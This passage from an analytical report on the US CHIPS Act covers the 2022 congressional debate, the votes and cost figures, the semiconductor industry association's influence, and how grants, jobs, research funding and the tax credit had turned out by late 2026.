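Sanders was the main opponent on the left. He supported making more chips in the United States but objected to what he called a "blank check" for profitable companies. By his figures, chip companies had spent nearly $250 billion on share buybacks over a decade and closed more than 780 US plants and other sites over 20 years. In *Sanders Files Amendment on Microchip Legislation to Restrict Blank Check Corporate Welfare*, he regarded Gelsinger's warning about Europe and Asia as extortion.

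Sanders proposed that companies taking grants be required to give the government shares or the right to buy them, stop buying back their own shares, keep jobs in the country and stay neutral when workers tried to form a union. He pointed out that the Senate had voted 96–0 for a pandemic relief law with such conditions.

Cantwell blocked the amendment, replying that chips were as essential as wheat and that the country couldn't ignore the loss of production to other countries. That answered people who opposed any subsidy, but Sanders did not, and she didn't address his question of what taxpayers should get in return. The bill banned companies from spending the grants on buybacks, but Sanders was right that the ban was weak, because a grant for a fab frees up a company's own money for buybacks.

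Conservative critics objected to the cost and to the principle of subsidies. The Wall Street Journal's editorial page warned that other industries would use competition with China to ask for money too, in a passage Sanders quoted. The National Taxpayers Union complained in *Senate Should Reject the Increasingly Costly CHIPS-Plus Act* that the possible cost had grown from $52 billion to $279 billion in days. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, answered with endorsements from three senior Trump administration officials, including the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer, who called chips the battleground of an "existential competition" with China. Schumer answered the free-market objection by saying that foreign governments were already funding their own companies. Neither reply addresses the concern about precedent, since other industries can make the same arguments.

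Several chip companies were also considering whether to oppose the bill if it had no design credit, Nellis reported. Someone at one of them estimated that Intel might collect $30 billion in grants and credits, and asked, "So $30 billion goes to your direct competitor, and you don't get a penny?" Intel competes with AMD and Nvidia in processors, so the concern was about subsidizing a rival as well as missing out on a subsidy.

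It is hard to tell how widespread this was, because the critics spoke anonymously and Nvidia declined to comment. The month before, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had signed an SIA letter urging Congress to act, according to Counterpoint Research's *US Chips Act Takes New Form Before August Recess, Leaves Some Unhappy* (2022). SIA kept asking for a design credit but supported the bill without one.

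Intel and other manufacturers lobbied against limits on making chips in China, according to The Hill. Congress kept limits in the law, and companies that took grants had to accept a ten-year restriction on expanding advanced production there.

### The votes and the price

The Senate passed the bill on July 27, 2022, by 64 votes to 33. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, two fewer than in 2021. Opponents included Mike Crapo, an original sponsor of the FABS Act, and Tom Cotton, who had introduced the American Foundries Act in 2020. The bill needed Republican votes because Sanders had raised a budget objection that took 60 votes to overcome, and only 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to do so.

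The House vote briefly looked less certain. Republicans had threatened to oppose the chip bill if Democrats went ahead with their separate spending package. Hours after the Senate vote, Joe Manchin, the Democrat who had been holding up that package, announced a deal to pass a version of it. Gordon (2022), in *Chips Act giving chipmakers $52 billion seemed destined for bipartisan support*, called the announcement a "bombshell". House Republican leaders told their members to vote no, according to the Journal of Accountancy. On July 28, 24 Republicans voted yes and the bill passed 243 to 187, though the 219 Democratic votes would have been enough to pass it.

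When Congress passed the bill, Neuffer said it had "risen to a defining challenge of our time". When Biden signed the bill on August 9, Neuffer called it "a giant leap forward for American innovation and competitiveness" in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Applauds Enactment of CHIPS Act* (2022). He thanked Biden, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Senators Schumer, Cornyn and Warner, and the House sponsors of the FABS Act, Doris Matsui and Michael McCaul.

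News reports usually gave the price as $52 billion, but SIA's statement gave it as $79.3 billion. Both figures are correct. The smaller one is the money for the chip programs, and the larger one is the whole law's effect on the federal deficit through 2031. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346, as Amended by the Senate* (2022) breaks it down:

| Item | Money provided | Cost through 2031 |
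|---|---|---|
| Chip grants, research and related programs | $52.7 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Section 48D credit | no fixed total | $24.3 billion |
| Energy Department laboratories and other research | $6.0 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Wireless supply chains | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Supreme Court security | $0.02 billion | $0.02 billion |
| Total | | $79.3 billion |

The last item is included because Congress used an existing bill on court security to pass the chip measures. The figure of about $280 billion in some headlines includes roughly $200 billion that the law authorized, mostly for research, but did not provide.

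The official estimate of the credit's cost was also lower than SIA's predictions implied. In the August statement, SIA said the law would bring "hundreds of billions of dollars" of company investment. If $200 billion of that qualified for the credit, the credit would cost $50 billion, twice the official estimate. Some of the investment might come too late to qualify, but if the law worked as well as SIA expected, it would probably cost more than $79.3 billion.

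### What SIA got, and how much was its doing

SIA got far more money than it had first asked for, though less for research. Its May 2020 draft sought $37 billion and did not include a tax credit. The law's chip programs and tax credit came to about $77 billion, of which $63 billion was for factories, three times what the draft sought for them. The draft sought $17 billion for research, and the law provided about $11 billion for Commerce Department research and $2 billion for a defense program.

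SIA did not get the design credit or a permanent credit for factories. Congress also did not restore the immediate deduction for research costs, as Deloitte's *'CHIPs' bill with tax break for US semiconductor makers becomes law* notes. In 2025, Congress restored that deduction and raised the factory credit to 35%, but supporters were still introducing bills for a design credit that year.

SIA's influence is easiest to see in the arguments lawmakers used. Young told the Senate that the US share had fallen from nearly 40% to 12%. Cantwell used the $16.50 estimate for chip research without its caveats. In the Senate Finance Committee's *The Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors (FABS) Act*, the Senate bill's sponsors attributed "as much as 70 percent" of the cost difference to foreign subsidies, the top of the SIA-BCG range. Senators might have voted the same way without these numbers,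 but SIA had clearly supplied much of the public case.

Lobbying records suggest a smaller role for SIA in the effort to win votes. By autumn 2021, it had spent just over $1 million on lobbying that year, according to Truthout. Intel spent $2 million in the third quarter of 2022 alone and Micron $1.3 million, according to The Hill's *Chipmakers doubled lobbying spending in CHIPS Act push*. That quarter ended seven weeks after the signing, so some of the spending may have concerned how the government would distribute the money. Both companies hired former aides to Democratic leaders. Companies could also offer or withhold factories in particular states, which a trade group cannot do. Schumer promised the Senate jobs "from Albany, NY, to New Albany, OH", and Intel planned to build in New Albany.

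Schumer probably mattered more than any lobbyist. By his account, he and Young began work on the wider technology bill in 2019, before SIA's draft, and as majority leader he ordered committees to write the 2021 package and decided when the Senate would vote. Young, Cornyn and Wicker helped bring the Republican votes it needed. The administration supported the same $50 billion from early 2021, and the chip shortage gave members of both parties a local reason to vote for it. But the shortage can't explain the campaign's first success, because Congress authorized the programs before most of the car plants stopped.

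SIA's request for a design tax credit is a useful test of its own influence, because the shortage did little to support the request and governors could not expect new factories from it. The credit failed despite a bipartisan House bill and the backing of the fabless companies.

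## Has the law delivered what the campaign promised?

By late 2026, companies had announced about three times as much investment as the SIA-BCG study had forecast for a $50 billion program, but most of the big new fabs were unfinished. Chip manufacturing had also added fewer jobs than SIA had predicted. The grants survived a change of administration, some on new terms, and the tax credit grew, but most of the research program did not survive.

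### From announcements to chips

| Stage | Newest figure |
|---|---|
| Announced | more than $825 billion for over 160 projects (November 2026) |
| Starting construction | three large fabs or production lines in 2026, four in 2027 (October 2026 forecast) |
| Milestones at federally funded projects | 24 complete and 125 in progress, leaving out Intel (April 2026) |
| Working fabs in the Phoenix area | two of six (end of 2025) |
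| Chips produced | large-volume production at those two fabs, one since late 2024 and one since late 2025 |

The announced total comes from *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), a Korean news report. SIA's own tracker stood at $645 billion in January 2026, according to a copy on the website Granted AI. SIA starts counting in 2020, so its total includes plans companies announced before the law passed.

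Companies have invested much less than they have promised. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Wu and Liu, studies Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have promised about $300 billion through the 2030s. The county is further along than any other site, yet the companies had carried out less than a quarter of the plan by the end of 2025. If the same share of SIA's $645 billion had been spent nationwide, the total would be about $160 billion, compared with the $279 billion that the SIA-BCG study forecast for the whole decade.

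The study's forecast of 19 new fabs runs to 2030. Two of the largest projects may not open by then. Intel has moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and Micron has moved its first New York fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that one of the 40 projects with federal grants was complete, as MeriTalk reported.

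### The 2024 forecast

In May 2024, SIA and BCG published *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), which forecast that US capacity would grow 203% between 2022 and 2032, the fastest growth in the world. The US share of world capacity it forecast for 2032 was almost the same as the share the 2020 forecast gave for 2030, although the growth figure sounds far better.

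| | 2020 forecast, $50 billion program | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 12% in 2020 | 10% in 2022 |
| Final share | 13% to 14% in 2030 | 14% in 2032 |
| Final share without federal action | about 10% | 8% |
| Growth in US capacity | about 70% | 203% |
| Growth in world capacity | 56% | about 115% |

If US capacity triples and its share of world capacity rises only from 10% to 14%, world capacity must slightly more than double. The 8% share forecast without federal action would still mean US growth of about 70%, because it is a share of that larger total. In the forecast, federal action therefore accounts for roughly 130 of the 203 percentage points of US growth.

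The gain also looks bigger because it is measured from the lower 2022 share of 10%. Measured from 2020's 12%, a 14% share is a gain of two points instead of four. The 2020 study projected that, without new incentives, the US share would not fall to 10% until 2030, but the newer figures show it at 10% in 2022. Some of that drop may be real, since other countries were building faster, and some may come from differences in the data. CRS was still using the 2022 figure in July 2026, so there is little data yet to check the forecast against.

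Varadarajan and colleagues projected that the United States would attract 28% of the $2.3 trillion that companies would invest in fabs worldwide between 2024 and 2032. Equipment spending gives an early indication of whether it will. In October 2026, SEMI forecast that US spending on equipment for 300-millimeter fabs would rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, while world spending rose from about $149 billion to $227 billion (이, 2026, *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*). The US share would therefore be 12% in 2026 and 18% in 2029. SEMI's figures leave out buildings and fabs for smaller wafers, so the two measures differ, but the US share would have to rise sharply after 2029 to average 28% over the whole period.

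SIA has sometimes presented the forecast as if it had already come true. Its *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) describes $640 billion of announced investments as "more than tripling U.S. semiconductor manufacturing capacity".

### Jobs

In 2020, SIA forecast about 70,000 direct jobs, roughly 37,000 of them dependent on the federal program. In May 2021, SIA and Oxford Economics published a forecast of 42,000 new jobs in the industry. The main independent estimate, from *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025), is 15,000 to 16,000 jobs.

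Erten and colleagues compared 149 counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech industries but no chip plants. After the Senate passed the first version of the bill in June 2021, chip employment rose by about 110 more jobs per county in the first group. They also compared 83 counties that had fabs with counties that had only other chip facilities, and found a difference of 180 jobs per county. Multiplying each figure by the number of counties gives totals of about 16,400 and 14,900 jobs. They also found gains of 136 to 203 construction jobs per county.

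In a comment published with the paper, the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers to begin with. The method therefore gives little more than the average increase in counties with chip plants, whatever caused it. The data also omit counties where publication would reveal one company's numbers, and those counties had about a quarter of the industry's workers. National figures show that chip employment rose by about 20,000 from May 2021 to the end of 2022, stayed flat for more than a year, and began falling in late 2024.

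Wu and Liu found no net gain in chip manufacturing jobs in Maricopa County. They compared the county with a weighted mix of similar counties without large chip investments. In 2025, Maricopa's chip employment was 7%, or about 1,300 jobs, below that comparison. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting staff.

The gains were in other industries. By 2025, the county had about 14,900 extra construction jobs and 11,600 extra jobs at suppliers, mostly in wholesale trade and technical services. The construction jobs will end when building finishes, but that could take many years in Arizona because more than three-quarters of the plan is still to come.

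Wu and Liu put the cost at about $550,000 per job in federal grants alone, and close to $1 million with the tax credit. The second figure is probably somewhat high, because they applied the current 35% rate to fabs that started production when the rate was 25%. At 25%, the cost would be about $850,000. Both calculations also assume that none of the investment would have happened without federal money. If half of it would have happened anyway, the cost of each additional job doubles.

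These are poor results for a jobs program, though Congress also wanted a safer supply of chips. The results make SIA's job forecasts look optimistic. In its January 2026 tracker, SIA predicted 71,000 jobs at the new facilities, about as many as it had predicted in 2020, but from more than twice the investment.

### What happened to the grants

The Commerce Department signed most of the large grants between the November 2024 election and President Trump's inauguration, more than two years after the law passed. Before then, Samsung had delayed its Texas fab from 2024 to 2025 while reportedly pressing for its money, and TSMC had cited uncertainty about its grant as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab.

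In March 2025, Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the law and said tariffs were a better way to bring fabs to the United States. His administration kept the grants but reopened the terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a grant of 4% or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million. As of July 2026, CRS had found no grant that the Commerce Department had publicly cut or withdrawn.

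By that month, the department had awarded $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). The department had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Companies other than Intel get most of their money by completing milestones, such as finishing a building or reaching a minimum level of production. They had met every contractual due date, though nine unfinished milestones were behind the expected schedule.

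Intel accounts for $7.9 billion of the $13.1 billion. In August 2025, the government agreed to pay Intel the rest of its grant, along with $3.2 billion from a separate defense program, in return for 9.9% of the company. The shares were worth $8.9 billion at the time and $44.6 billion in July 2026, an unrealized gain larger than all the grants combined.

But the department also dropped Intel's remaining milestones. It now counts all six Intel projects as complete because Intel has spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, although the Ohio fab is years from opening and Intel said in 2025 that it might cancel the fab for lack of customers. In 2022, Bernie Sanders had wanted the government to receive shares in addition to imposing the other conditions. Taxpayers now share in Intel's profits but have lost their main means of making sure that it builds the fabs.

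Smaller companies have done less well. In June 2026, CRS found 12 that had preliminary agreements but no public record of a final grant. The largest of these agreements was Wolfspeed's, for $750 million. GAO lists final awards for two of the 12, Bosch and Powerex, by mid-July. Seven of the nine projects that the department added in the year to July 2026 are for materials, including rare-earth mining and magnets. These may be useful to chipmakers, but they are very different from the fabs in SIA's forecasts.

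### What happened to the research money

The research programs have fared worst. By mid-2026, the Commerce Department had spent about $507 million, or 5%, of the $11 billion Congress provided for them, and had canceled awards worth $7.8 billion.

Most of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that the department had helped create to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities as members and was planning three research facilities. In August 2025, the department canceled the award, saying that it had never had the legal authority to set up Natcast. The Justice Department had approved the arrangement but later changed its mind. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month.

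The department also ended a $285 million institute for computer models of chip production and one of three $100 million packaging awards. It paid little or nothing on the other two packaging awards. About 65 measurement projects at the department's own laboratories have continued.

It has since put $900 million into three companies in exchange for shares, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to use AI to look for new chipmaking materials. It also plans to put about $2 billion into quantum computing. GAO found no explanation of how these investments fit the programs that Congress required. It estimated that the technology center had lost at least two years of planning because of the change of approach, a delay that would be expensive if SIA's $16.50 estimate is right.

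### The 35% credit and its deadline

Trump's tax law of July 4, 2025 raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% for equipment and buildings that companies put into service after 2025. For the model logic fab in the SIA-BCG study, the credit is now worth $7 billion, more than the $5.7 billion needed to match Taiwan's cost.

Congress did not change the deadline. To claim the credit, a company must begin construction by December 31, 2026, but it can finish later.

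One of Neuffer's last campaigns at SIA was to extend the credit. On May 14, 2026, SIA and 17 other groups wrote to Congress asking it to push back the deadline and, again, to expand the credit to cover chip design. Neuffer called the credit "a major driver of America's recent semiconductor resurgence". The letter's supporters came from industries including AI, cloud computing, defense and cars, much like the 2021 coalition.

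On August 5, Senators Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Finance Committee, promised to work to extend the advanced manufacturing investment credit (Senate Finance Committee, *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). Crapo had voted against the 2022 law. The senators did not mention chip design in their promise. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* describes separate bills that would expand the credit to cover chipmaking materials and factories in space.

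Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a five-year extension on November 19, and SIA called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year. As of November 27, the bill was with the Finance Committee, according to 박, which left Congress only December to act. *美 민주당 의회 장악…삼성·SK하이닉스, 반도체 35% 세액공제 연장 주목* (서, 2026) noted that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections added another uncertainty. In early December, with less than four weeks left before the deadline, Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona (The White House, *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance*, 2026).

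Extending the tax credit could be expensive. If half of the $825 billion in announced investment qualified at 35%, the credit would cost about $144 billion, six times the official 2022 estimate.

### How much did the law cause?

SIA's case rests mainly on timing. Congress offered the money, and companies announced hundreds of billions of dollars in projects. Varadarajan and colleagues make a similar argument with a forecast. They estimate that the United States would have attracted 9% of world investment in fabs at the pace before the law, and they now expect 28%. The comparison shows how much the outlook has changed, but it can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed after 2022.

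Companies had planned some of the investment before the law passed. TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Arizona in May 2020, before anyone had introduced a chip bill. Intel then announced $20 billion for Arizona and another $20 billion for Ohio, and Samsung announced $17 billion for Texas, also before the law passed. These four plans total $69 billion, the amount the SIA-BCG study projected companies would spend by 2030 with no new program.

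That doesn't prove the companies would have built without help. Federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers, and Congress had authorized the grants by the time Intel announced its plans. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the law before submitting plans for its second fab in New York. But the study's baseline was probably too low, or else companies were counting on the money well before they had it.

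Erten and colleagues favor the second explanation because chip employment began rising around the time of the Senate's 2021 vote. Verhoogen drew a strong conclusion from this in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, saying that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway".

The evidence for that is weaker than he suggests. Nearly all the hiring came before the law passed and years before the first grants, during a worldwide chip shortage that gave companies another reason to hire. Erten and colleagues argue that the shortage was not the cause, because chip employment growth in Germany did not speed up at the same time. Chodorow-Reich found that it did, once he removed jumps in the German data caused by plants changing category. He still accepts that US chip employment grew faster than employment in similar industries would predict. He suggests that the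 shortage may have made companies expand somewhere, and the promise of subsidies may have led them to choose the United States.

Demand for AI chips explains why companies want more fabs, but not why they would put them in Arizona instead of Taiwan. SEMI expects US equipment spending to rise by $22.5 billion between 2026 and 2029. If it grew only as fast as the world's, it would rise by about $9.5 billion. The other $13 billion is roughly the shift toward the United States. The credit could explain some of that shift, along with the grants, tariffs and customers' worries about Taiwan.

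Demand still seems to determine when a fab opens. TSMC moved up the start of production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027 because of AI orders, while Intel delayed its Ohio project despite receiving the largest CHIPS Act grant. *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level* (Crane 2026) attributes the recent surge of investment in Texas to AI and national security.

The credit is more likely than the grants to have affected the later and larger plans. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is under 4% of what it has promised to invest, and it raised that promise without getting a bigger grant. A 35% credit is large enough to matter to any company. Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive, argued in November 2026 that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes it affordable. His argument is plausible, and it implies that neither policy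 alone accounts for the result.

The credit has also rewarded decisions that companies had already made. The clearest case is the 2025 increase to 35%, which applies to fabs that were already under construction when Congress passed it. A company with $10 billion of equipment still to install at such a fab gets an extra $1 billion, whether or not the higher rate changed its plans. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and the AI buildout and wants Congress to let it expire. Chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, which makes it harder to argue that the industry needs help to expand. SIA has a better argument for subsidizing expansion in the United States, but the 35% rate is more than the cost gap in its own 2020 study would justify.
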